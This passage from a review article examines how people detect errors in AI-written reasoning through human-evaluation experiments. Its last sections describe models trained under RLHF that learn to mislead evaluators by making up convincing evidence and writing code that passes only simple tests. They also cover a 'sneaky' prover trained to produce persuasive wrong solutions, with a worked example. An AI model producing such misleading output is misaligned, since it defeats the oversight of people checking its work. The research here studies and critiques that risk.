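| Invention | 66.3% | 1.4 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The d′ values, which measure how well readers tell flawed texts from clean ones, are calculated here from the published percentages. If these readers saw a clean text and a flawed one side by side, they would identify the flawed one about 70 per cent of the time when the flaw was an omission and 86 per cent when it was a contradiction.

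### When readers disagree with the verdict

Park and colleagues took the situations from a benchmark called MORALISE, which labels each one as acceptable or unacceptable. Half the texts reached the same verdict as the label and half reached the opposite one. This made a large difference to how many readers flagged an error:

| Text | Verdict matched the label | Verdict contradicted the label |
|---|---|---|
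| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invention | 51% | 78% |

Readers flagged more errors of every kind when the verdict contradicted the label, but they were no better at telling flawed texts from clean ones. Their sensitivity (d′) to omissions was about 1.3 when the verdict matched the label and 0.6 when it did not. For contradictions, it was 1.9 and 1.5. Omissions were the hardest error to detect whether or not the verdict matched, although each percentage comes from only about 100 readers.

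Park and colleagues suggest that some readers treated a verdict they disagreed with as evidence of an error in the reasoning. This can be sensible, because a sound argument can't have a false conclusion. The labels also record only annotators' opinions on a moral question. If a reader reasonably disagrees with the label, it is unclear whether flagging the "clean" text is a false alarm, a problem that an experiment on arithmetic would not have.

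The verdict also had more influence on trust than the flaw did. A text that contained a contradiction but reached the benchmark's verdict got an average trust rating of 3.10, compared with 1.97 for a clean text that reached the opposite verdict. Across all readers, agreement and trust correlated at 0.82. Flagging an error correlated at only −0.29 with agreement and −0.45 with trust. The 0.82 is probably somewhat inflated, because each reader rated agreement and trust one after the other, on the same scale and for the same text.

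Readers who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as readers of clean texts did. On flawed texts, the average trust rating was 3.12 among those who reported no error and 1.99 among those who reported one. The researchers could not control who noticed the error, so this doesn't prove that noticing it lowered trust. People who distrusted the system from the start may have been more willing to say it had made a mistake.

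### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied how certain the texts sounded. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", neutral ones used "likely" and "suggests", and confident ones used "definitely" and "obvious".

| Tone | Readers who flagged an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

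Readers reported fewer errors when the wording was confident, but their agreement and trust did not change significantly. Park and colleagues conclude that confidence makes readers scrutinize reasoning less.

The percentages seem to include clean texts as well as flawed ones. They average 46 per cent, which is close to the roughly 48 per cent of texts that readers flagged across all four versions and well below the 58 per cent of flawed texts they flagged. Confident wording may therefore have made readers less willing to report any error, real or imagined, without making them worse at telling flawed texts from clean ones. Researchers would need to compare clean and flawed texts within each tone to separate the two effects. Either way, readers who raise fewer objections will let more real errors pass.

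### Which format helps readers find the error

The same solution can appear as a list of steps, as a plan followed by its execution, or as a series of smaller questions. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six such formats on 50 participants recruited in university classes. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, logic and factual question-answering problems in all six formats. The researchers kept only the problems it got right every time, and planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some solutions.

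In the error-finding task, each participant saw one problem in all six formats, some correct and some flawed. They had to pick the faulty step, say there was no error, or say they could not tell. After the study, they chose the format they had found most helpful for evaluating AI outputs.

| Format | Chosen as most helpful | Flawed texts flagged | Correct texts flagged | Right step picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
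| Direct answer | 3 | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 |
| Step by step | 11 | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 |
| Several attempts, majority answer | 0 | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 |
| Ordered subproblems | 11 | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 |
| Reusable template | 7 | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 |

The other five participants saw no difference or were not sure. The last column counts only flawed texts where the participant picked a particular step.

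Participants flagged between 92 and 96 per cent of the flawed texts in every format. The formats differed more in whether people could locate the error. With step-by-step text, 95 per cent of the steps they picked were the right ones, compared with 57 per cent for the plan-then-solution format, which was the most popular. Part of this gap may arise because a false premise can appear in the plan and again when the model carries it out, which gives the reader two reasonable places to point to.

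Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats that are not the best for checking. The evidence for this is thin. The most popular format beat step-by-step text by only two votes, and when the researchers asked which format made errors easiest to detect, step-by-step text came first, with 16 of 50 votes. They also emphasise that false alarms were more common with ordered subproblems (5 of 24 texts, or 21 per cent) than with step-by-step text (2 of 26, or 8 per cent). But chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. A larger study could easily rank the formats differently.

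The participants were much better at detecting errors than those in Park and colleagues' study. The d′ values for the six formats range from about 2.2 to 2.9, though each has a standard error of roughly 0.5. A wrong calculation is easier to check than a moral argument, and participants who saw the same problem six times could also compare the versions. Lim and colleagues counted "I cannot determine" as flagging an error, which raises both the detection and false-alarm rates.

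In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 people check school maths solutions for nine types of planted error, including missing steps and contradictions. The detection rate was 73.5 per cent with ordinary step-by-step text and 85.6 per cent with an interactive diagram of the steps. But 450 of the 500 solutions in the collection were flawed, so anyone who came to expect errors would have had an advantage.

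### Why omissions are harder to see

A reader can point to a contradiction or an invention in the text, but to find an omission, they have to work out what the argument needs and then notice that it is missing. In the dog example, anyone who can see the dog running loose in the image may supply the missing sentence without realising it.

Readers can reasonably let an omission pass, since people often leave obvious premises unstated. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of the sentences they removed may have seemed too obvious to mention. For those texts, a low detection rate would reflect charitable reading rather than carelessness. It would be more worrying if readers also accepted arguments whose missing premise was false, but the experiment didn't test such arguments separately.

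The wording of the question may matter too. A reader can notice a gap and still not call it "a factual or logical error". Park and colleagues tested this with an automatic marker by giving it three different instructions:

| Instruction to the marker | Omissions flagged | Clean texts flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a factual or logical error | 31% | 20% | 0.3 |
| Use definitions of the three error types | 79% | 20% | 1.6 |
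| Also check for a missing premise | 90% | 50% | 1.3 |

Giving the marker a definition of an omission made it much better at finding omissions, without more false alarms. Telling it to look hard for a missing premise mostly made it more likely to flag any argument. The researchers did not give human readers these definitions, so it is unclear how much of the 39.4 per cent detection rate comes from poor reasoning and how much from the vague question.

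The small effect of validity in Danry and colleagues' study fits this pattern. Their invalid explanations also lacked a link between the explanation and the label. Readers gave less credence to false headlines when that link was missing, but only by about a quarter of a point at most on the published averages. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), a study of fallacious arguments, found that readers rated arguments as more convincing when they detected no fallacy. Together, these results suggest that people care about logic but often fail to notice when it is missing.

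Omissions may also be the most common of the three errors in practice. When Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mark texts that six models had written without planted errors, it found more omissions than contradictions or inventions. It is less clear how common these errors really are. In a smaller check, the marker found errors in 23 per cent of GPT-5.2's own texts under the original prompt. But the marking instructions also produced false alarms in 20 per cent of texts that humans had verified as clean, so many of the errors found in GPT-5.2's texts could be false alarms too.

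### Planted errors and ordinary reading

A model's own mistakes can be subtler than planted ones, spread over several steps, or mixed with other mistakes. They are also more common on problems that are hard for the model, and many of those are hard for the reader too. Lim and colleagues instead favored problems that were easier for the model. They required GPT-5 to answer correctly in all six formats, and only 27 of the 140 problems they tried qualified. The high detection rates in their study may not hold for a proof or a medical argument that the reader could not have produced alone.

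Asking people to look for errors also changes how they read. Even the trust ratings in Park and colleagues' study came after a question about errors, so readers already had a reason to doubt the text. Readers in the headline study weren't asked about errors, but they had to judge whether each claim was true, which most people don't do explicitly when they read the news.

Some evidence suggests that people read much less closely without such a request. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that 87 per cent of participants who saw an attention test hidden inside an AI explanation failed it. This was close to a worst case, because participants had little reason to read on. The test appeared in the easiest task, after all of them had chosen the correct answer and the AI had agreed. The paper also says that the test was too well hidden.

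Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports an experiment with 359 people who could consult ChatGPT while answering questions. They followed its advice 92.7 per cent of the time when it was correct and 79.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.6, slightly below the figure for omissions in Park and colleagues' study. But the errors in this experiment were wrong answers, and some people counted as following a wrong answer may have reached it on their own.

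Researchers can plant errors more naturally by putting them in something people are using for another purpose. Stevens News describes a chatbot that researchers built to teach introductory statistics on a page resembling an online course platform. They programmed it to make certain mistakes, then studied whether learners would detect them and where learners struggled. These learners had to judge explanations of a subject they didn't yet know. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), from the same group, write in a later paper, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, that learners often engage shallowly with chatbots and miss their errors. They attribute this to excessive trust, mental overload and a preference for short-term gains.

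## Reader experiments that vary wording, source and form of explanation

Researchers can plant an error in a text while keeping its presentation the same. They can also keep the argument fixed and change its wording, its apparent author or the explanation that comes with it. If readers' belief in the argument then changes, the cause must be something other than its soundness.

The most informative experiments vary presentation and content separately. A researcher could write a correct text and one with a hallucination, each in a fluent and a curt style, and show each reader one of the four versions.

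A design like this produces four average ratings, which can show whether the effect of one factor depends on the other, called an interaction. If fluent wording raised the ratings of correct and hallucinated texts equally, there would be no interaction, and fluency would just make readers easier to convince. If it raised only the ratings of hallucinated texts, it would make readers worse at telling the two apart.

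### Human and AI labels

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found a large interaction of the second kind. They showed 505 people in the United States 32 comments on news articles and asked them to rate each comment's logical accuracy from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained one of eight common fallacies, such as a slippery slope or a hasty generalization. One commenter argued that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition.

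Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels. The labels did not depend on the comments' real origin, since people had written all of them with AI assistance.

| Label | Rating of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
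| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Comments without a fallacy averaged 3.84, and the label made little difference to their ratings. Readers who saw no label rated these comments about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones, but readers who saw the human label rated them only about half a point higher. The human label made readers worse at telling good arguments from bad ones, rather than more generous in general, since general generosity should also have raised the ratings of the better comments, which had room to rise.

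People who saw either of the first two labels also spent less time on the task, about 25 minutes compared with 28 for everyone else, or roughly six seconds less per comment. They were just as confident in their judgements.

Readers rated fallacious comments about the same with an AI label as with no label, but were more lenient when they thought a person had written the comment or at least supplied its ideas. They took "human with AI assistance" to mean that a person had the ideas and AI polished them, and "AI with human assistance" to mean the opposite. Excessive trust in AI, a common worry, can't fully explain these ratings, because it should have made readers more lenient toward comments labeled as AI.

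The unlabelled comments did surprisingly badly, given that readers of a news site would normally assume a person wrote them. Participants had just read an introduction to logical fallacies, so they may have been suspicious by default and relaxed only when the label mentioned a person first.

These results don't show that people are generally sceptical of AI. In the previous section's headline experiment, an AI system's verdict changed people's beliefs considerably, but those readers had to judge facts they often couldn't check. Here, the flaws were in the arguments themselves. A person might rely too much on a chatbot for facts and still be strict with an argument labelled as AI. When someone posts a chatbot's argument under their own name, it carries a misleading human label, and readers may be less likely to notice a fallacy.

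Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to three models, whose ratings hardly changed with the label. The researchers suggest using models to check this human bias. But the models did not separate the two kinds of comment especially well. Their ratings of the two kinds differed by 1.24 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, all smaller than the difference for people who saw no label. This comparison is rough because people and models may use a five-point scale differently, but it suggests that hiding the author could help as much as adding a model.

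### Conversational, warm and polite chatbots

A chatbot can also seem human because of how it writes. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list and received a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One answer claimed that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

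Participants found the chatbot more credible when it was more conversational. Liao and Sundar explain this with what they call the negative machine heuristic, people's tendency to assume that machines lack human intuition and judgement. A conversational style weakened that assumption. This fits the label experiment, where signs of a human author also made bad content more acceptable.

Every answer in the experiment was false, so it can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones. The style might make true answers more credible too. In signal detection terms, the threshold for acceptance fell, but discrimination (d′) is unknown.

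Other studies of search and question answering had similar results. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) report that people judged information more credible when it was presented as a conversation. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that users agreed more with a warmer chatbot's wrong answers, even though they had fact-checking tools.

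But Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin report in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* that politeness made people taking a difficult quiz less susceptible to hallucinations. These findings don't contradict one another, because politeness, warmth and a conversational style are different things, but we can't assume that any friendlier wording will make readers more gullible. As the previous section described, confident wording made readers report fewer errors but did not clearly change their trust.

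Wording may also affect how people fill in a questionnaire. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators scored chatbots' answers on separate criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. They often conflated these criteria, and relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. If readers do the same in an experiment, a high score for "accuracy" may partly reflect good writing. The study was mainly interpretive and used different chatbots' answers, so it can't isolate the effect of wording as a randomized experiment can.

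### Reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards

DeepSeek-R1 shows its full reasoning trace, while chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether these traces or summaries help people judge an answer they couldn't work out themselves.

They recruited high-school graduates and gave each of them eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The five groups, of about 25 people each, saw different material:

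- the answer alone;
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace;
- the answer with a summary of that trace;
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, in which another model, DeepSeek V3, argued that the answer was correct;
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek V3 argued both for and against it.

| Material shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Explanations rated helpful |
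|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 64.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 72.4% |

The d′ values are calculated from the published acceptance rates. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations made people more likely to accept answers whether or not they were right, and that only two-sided explanations improved their ability to tell the difference. The results support only part of this conclusion. Readers who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than readers who saw the answer alone, but no more wrong ones, and they had the highest d′ of any group. The results for one-sided explanations fit the conclusion better, but acceptance of wrong answers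 rose by less than four percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

Overall accuracy was 60.4 per cent with either the trace or the two-sided explanation. Readers accepted 64.5 per cent of all answers when they saw the trace, and 57.3 per cent when they saw arguments for and against, the same share as with the answer alone. Two-sided explanations therefore seem to have helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones without making them more accepting overall. Traces seem to have helped somewhat with this, but also to have made readers somewhat more accepting.

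Even these differences are uncertain. Each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so the difference between two groups' d′ values has a standard error of at least about 0.26, as in the first section's invented example. The improvements over the answer alone were 0.42 for traces and 0.38 for two-sided explanations, or about one and a half standard errors each. The study does not establish that either helped, let alone that one helped more than the other.

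The paper's main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which differs from the false acceptance rate. False trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer, at 47.3 per cent, and ranged from 40.9 to 43.9 per cent in the other four groups. These figures contradict the paper's statement that traces and one-sided explanations raised false trust above the baseline.

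False trust also depends on the share of answers that are wrong. If 95 per cent of the answers had been right and readers of the traces had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, their false trust would have fallen from 41.9 per cent to about 4 per cent. A figure measured with half the answers wrong is therefore a poor estimate of how often a more reliable system would mislead people.

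The most revealing result may be the helpfulness ratings, in which Palod and colleagues asked whether each explanation helped the reader understand how the AI had reached its answer. Readers rated the one-sided explanation highest and R1's own trace lowest. But DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided explanation after R1 had produced the answer. Such a text can't describe what led R1 to its answer, though R1's trace may not be faithful either. These readers apparently mistook a clear justification for an account of how R1 reached its answer.

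When readers called a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent when they did not. Their judgements were also less accurate when they called the trace helpful, at 56 per cent compared with 67 per cent. Palod and colleagues take this as evidence that convincing explanations make people worse at detecting errors. But readers rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called the trace helpful because they had already decided the answer was right.

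### Response length

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether the length of an explanation affects how well people detect errors. They paid 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's responses to 15 critical-thinking questions, such as whether a statement depends on a certain assumption. Each response had a short analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven responses, the researchers kept the analysis but changed the conclusion to the wrong one. They then sorted the 15 responses into three groups by length.

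| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses accepted | 72% | 81% | 80% |
| Wrong responses accepted | 76% | 46% | 69% |
| 95% confidence interval for wrong responses | 58–87% | 29–64% | 51–83% |

Readers appeared to detect errors best in medium-length responses, as Friedman and colleagues had predicted. When responses were short, readers accepted wrong conclusions about as often as right ones. Both findings are estimates from a statistical model.

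The small number of responses is a bigger problem than the number of people. Each question had only one response, so each length group contained about five responses, of which only two or three were wrong. If one medium-length response had an especially obvious error, it could account for much of the difference. Recruiting 2,400 people would give a very precise estimate for the seven wrong responses, but would hardly help show whether length caused the difference. To test that, researchers would need to write each response at several lengths and randomly assign each person a version.

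Although the study was small, its 168 judgements of wrong responses were enough to show a large effect. In at least the short and long groups, participants were much less accurate on wrong responses than on correct ones. This is reasonable evidence that these participants often failed to reject a wrong conclusion, even when the analysis above it supported the opposite answer. The result about length is better treated as a hypothesis, and it covers a narrow range because the longest response had 150 words, far fewer than many reasoning traces.

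### What the readers could check

An effect of wording means something different when readers could have checked the content, as they could in the label and length experiments. A reader could find a hasty generalization by comparing its evidence with its conclusion, or a changed conclusion by comparing it with the analysis. If a label or a change in length affected the verdict, the reader had missed something on the page. Neither task was easy, though. Even expert annotators disagreed considerably about the fallacies in the collection from which Nahar and colleagues took their comments.

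The exam experiment was different because Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that participants were unlikely to solve. Participants knew enough to follow some of an explanation, but usually had to judge the answer by how plausible the explanation seemed. This can be sensible if plausible explanations accompany right answers more often than wrong ones, but it fails when a model can make its explanations equally plausible for both.

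Participants also said how familiar they were with each problem. Those who said they couldn't solve it judged 47 per cent of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and 59 per cent when they also saw the trace. Those who said they knew the solution did best with the answer alone, at 80 per cent, compared with 64 per cent with the trace. The subgroups are small and self-selected, but the pattern suggests that a trace might help a novice and distract someone who can already check the answer.

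The health experiment falls somewhere in between. Many people know enough to doubt that ginger is better than chemotherapy, but few could assess a less familiar medical claim from memory. Liao and Sundar gave some participants a way to check the answer, so their experiment could also test whether people would check it.

### Remedies and their costs

A warning is the easiest remedy because it adds almost nothing to read, but it could make people distrust good content as well as bad. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) tested this with 419 people, using texts with no hallucination, a minor one or a major one. The warning made both kinds of hallucination seem less accurate and had no significant effect on how accurate the genuine texts seemed. It also led people to "dislike" more of the content.

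Liao and Sundar got a less encouraging result. They compared a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a button that people could click to check the answer, a button they had to click before continuing, and no such feature. The icon did not reduce trust. Only people who clicked a button became more sceptical, and nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it.

People who choose to click may already be more doubtful, so comparing them with people who don't click could exaggerate the benefit of checking. The compulsory button avoids this if researchers compare everyone who had to click with everyone who had no button. But since every answer was false, even a tool that made people distrust every answer would have looked like a success. A useful test would include correct answers and measure whether people still believed them after checking.

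Verification also takes time for every answer, including the correct ones. A compulsory button slows everyone down, while an optional one doesn't help people who never click it. Verification also requires a reliable source to check against, which may not exist for a new argument or an unusual question.

Two-sided explanations don't need an outside source, but they give people more to read. Even when an answer is right, they include a model-generated argument against it, which may persuade some readers to reject it. Readers of two-sided explanations accepted wrong answers about 7 percentage points less often than readers of the full trace, but they also accepted right answers about 7 points less often.

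That trade-off looks worse when the model is usually right. If 95 per cent of its answers were right and acceptance rates stayed the same, readers of the trace would judge 74 per cent of answers correctly, and readers of two-sided explanations 67 per cent. Two-sided explanations would then be the better choice only if accepting a wrong answer did about 20 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That ratio might be reasonable for a drug dose, but not for a film recommendation. The calculation uses rates from a small experiment, and readers might behave differently if they knew that the model was usually right.

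Hiding the author's identity is easy, and in the label experiment it avoided the leniency that came with a human label. But participants liked having no label least. Hiding the author's identity would also remove useful information when that identity is evidence of reliability, as when a specialist writes about their own field. Nahar and colleagues instead suggest tools that draw attention to the argument, such as automatic fallacy detection, though they did not test any.

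The people who most need a tool may not use it, even when it is available. Yazan and colleagues found that some users always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did, depending on the users' own characteristics. People who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Several AI systems can also make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

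## Experiments that train or instruct a model to convince

In the reader experiments described so far, researchers chose or edited the texts. They can also train a model to win people's approval, or instruct it to change their minds, and then measure how well people judge what it writes. The training experiments test the concern, raised in the first section, that RLHF can reward a convincing error as much as a correct step.

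### How training for approval could go wrong

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities:

- true correctness: whether the output is right, according to experts with unlimited time or a full set of tests;
- human approval: whether a person with limited time judges it right;
- the proxy score: the number that training actually raises, usually a reward model's prediction of human approval.

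Developers want correct answers, but measuring correctness takes a lot of work, so they train on the proxy score. Suppose the people who rate answers like to see quotations from the source but rarely check them. A reward model trained on their ratings will give extra points for quotations. The model being trained can earn those points by finding real quotations, which may also help it answer correctly, or by making them up.

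People will notice if the model invents them badly, so the proxy score will rise without approval, and the developers will see that something is wrong. But if it invents them well, approval will rise too, even though the answers are no more accurate. Wen and colleagues call this "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended"). Researchers who measured only approval would mistake it for progress.

### Wen and colleagues' experiment

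Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In the reading task, the model received a question about a long passage from the QuALITY dataset, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem from APPS, a collection of coding challenges. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

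They used two small models, Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming, and trained them with three different proxy scores:

- Reading, task-specific: a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions.
- Reading, general: a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.
- Programming: whether the program passed the two easiest tests.

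The programming score was deliberately crude. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The score correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts less closely, at 0.49.

For the reading task, 35 evaluators from the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests. The researchers had hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, but dropped those who did badly during practice, agreed blindly with the model or seemed to be using ChatGPT. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. In programming,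 pay ranged from $9 for a fully confident correct verdict to $1 for a fully confident wrong one.

Evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions in each dataset, without knowing whether the output came from the model before or after training. Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but the evaluators' verdicts changed a great deal:

| | Reading, task-specific | Reading, general | Programming |
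|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Extra wrong outputs accepted, per 100 outputs | 11 | 8 | 14 |
| Extra right outputs accepted, per 100 outputs | −5 | 1 | 0 |

If correctness stayed exactly the same, the last two rows can be calculated from the first two. Approval counts all accepted outputs, while errors are wrong outputs accepted plus right outputs rejected. Adding the change in errors to the change in approval and halving the result therefore gives the increase in wrong outputs accepted. Subtracting the change in errors instead, then halving, gives the increase in right outputs accepted.

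Nearly all the extra approval went to wrong outputs, so the evaluators became more generous and also worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. With the task-specific score, they were less accurate than a coin toss.

The false acceptance rates cover only the roughly 100 questions in each setting that the model got wrong both before and after training. With that many questions, increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance. Evaluators also tried at least as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

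According to their comments, the reading model before training sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other, or made up evidence unrelated to its choice. After training, it argued consistently and its made-up evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed simple tests. In one example, its program passed 26.8 per cent of the official tests, while the original model's passed 58.3 per cent. But the trained model's program passed every test that an evaluator wrote, while the original's failed the first one.

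As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead. Correctness then rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and false acceptance increased much less. This suggests that the proxy scores caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### The critique and the failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this work. When they reran the code for the reading task with the general reward model, they at first got the same pattern, with the proxy score rising and accuracy falling slightly. But the trained models answered with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they trace this to two problems in the code.

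During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the model being trained usually had to guess. The reward model was given the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding plausible but could hardly check whether it was true.

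Chandna and colleagues then trained a model with both problems fixed. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Llama 2 could not take in such long texts, so they replaced it with Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52 to about 50 per cent.

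To separate the effects of these changes, the researchers shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the new model and instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full story. They also report that "reward hacking", which they define as the proxy score rising while accuracy falls, disappeared even in this version. But the original hypothesis doesn't require accuracy to fall, because people will accept more wrong answers if arguments become more convincing while accuracy stays at chance.

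The replication also did not include human evaluators. A model that is right 72 per cent of the time makes fewer errors, but those errors could be more convincing than before, and only a new human study could show whether they are. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the reading task with the task-specific reward model or retrain the programming model. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and they had a limited academic budget.

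The original researchers reply that they deliberately gave the reward model too little information, to simulate human judges who don't have time to check long documents. They add that they never prompted or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive people, and that common training software often shortens texts.

The first point is a reasonable defence of the reward model, since real raters often judge without checking the source. It doesn't explain why the model in training should also lack most of the story. A developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid this. The original paper describes its method as a standard form of RLHF but doesn't mention the missing text.

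The evaluators' results are still valid for the models they judged. They show that training on a flawed score can make a model's wrong answers more convincing, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does this, or by how much. The critique affects the programming result less. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that the general risk is plausible, and say that training on feedback from a product's users, rather than paid raters, has already produced models that mislead people.

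### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Training on correctness alone removes the incentive to please raters, but it can make reasoning harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

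The researchers' remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The prover learns two roles. In the helpful role, it gets the most reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it gets the most reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
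3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, and both models start again from their original state.

As the verifier trains on more sneaky solutions, it becomes harder to fool. The helpful prover then has to write solutions that even a weak model can recognise as correct. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that people with little time would find these solutions easier to check.

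In the main human test, 75 contractors judged equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each stage of training, giving 15,983 verdicts in total. The contractors' accuracy and speed improved from round to round. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the original model, which solved fewer problems. The game prevented the usual loss of clarity but did not make solutions clearer than before training.

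The game reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the helpful prover was about 60 per cent accurate, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained only on correctness. The researchers call this loss the "legibility tax".

The game also produces a model that is good at misleading people. In one problem, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50, so they need three gallons and should pay $75 each. A sneaky solution set out every step neatly but gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which led to four gallons and a wrong answer of $100 each.

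In a pilot study, ten contractors became less accurate at judging sneaky solutions from later rounds. But Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may have improved with practice or grown tired. The paper's evidence that people found the helpful solutions easier to check is much stronger than its evidence that they found the sneaky ones harder to catch.

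Another version of the game, closer to the original worry about RLHF, gave the prover no assigned role and rewarded it only for convincing the verifier. With small verifiers, the prover eventually found wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly, so its accuracy fell below 20 per cent. After enough rounds of retraining, some larger verifiers withstood this for as long as the researchers kept training the prover. In the main game, though, a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, and a very small one made training unstable.

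Both games need problems with known answers. They reward final-answer accuracy and ease of checking, so any gain in soundness is indirect.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver is trained only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites the solution in a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answer. On grade-school maths problems, the solver scored 57.0 per cent and the translator 56.9 per cent. A single model trained by a method like Kirchner and colleagues' scored 22.3 per cent, but it had to write its checkable solution without working through the problem first, which may explain part of the gap.

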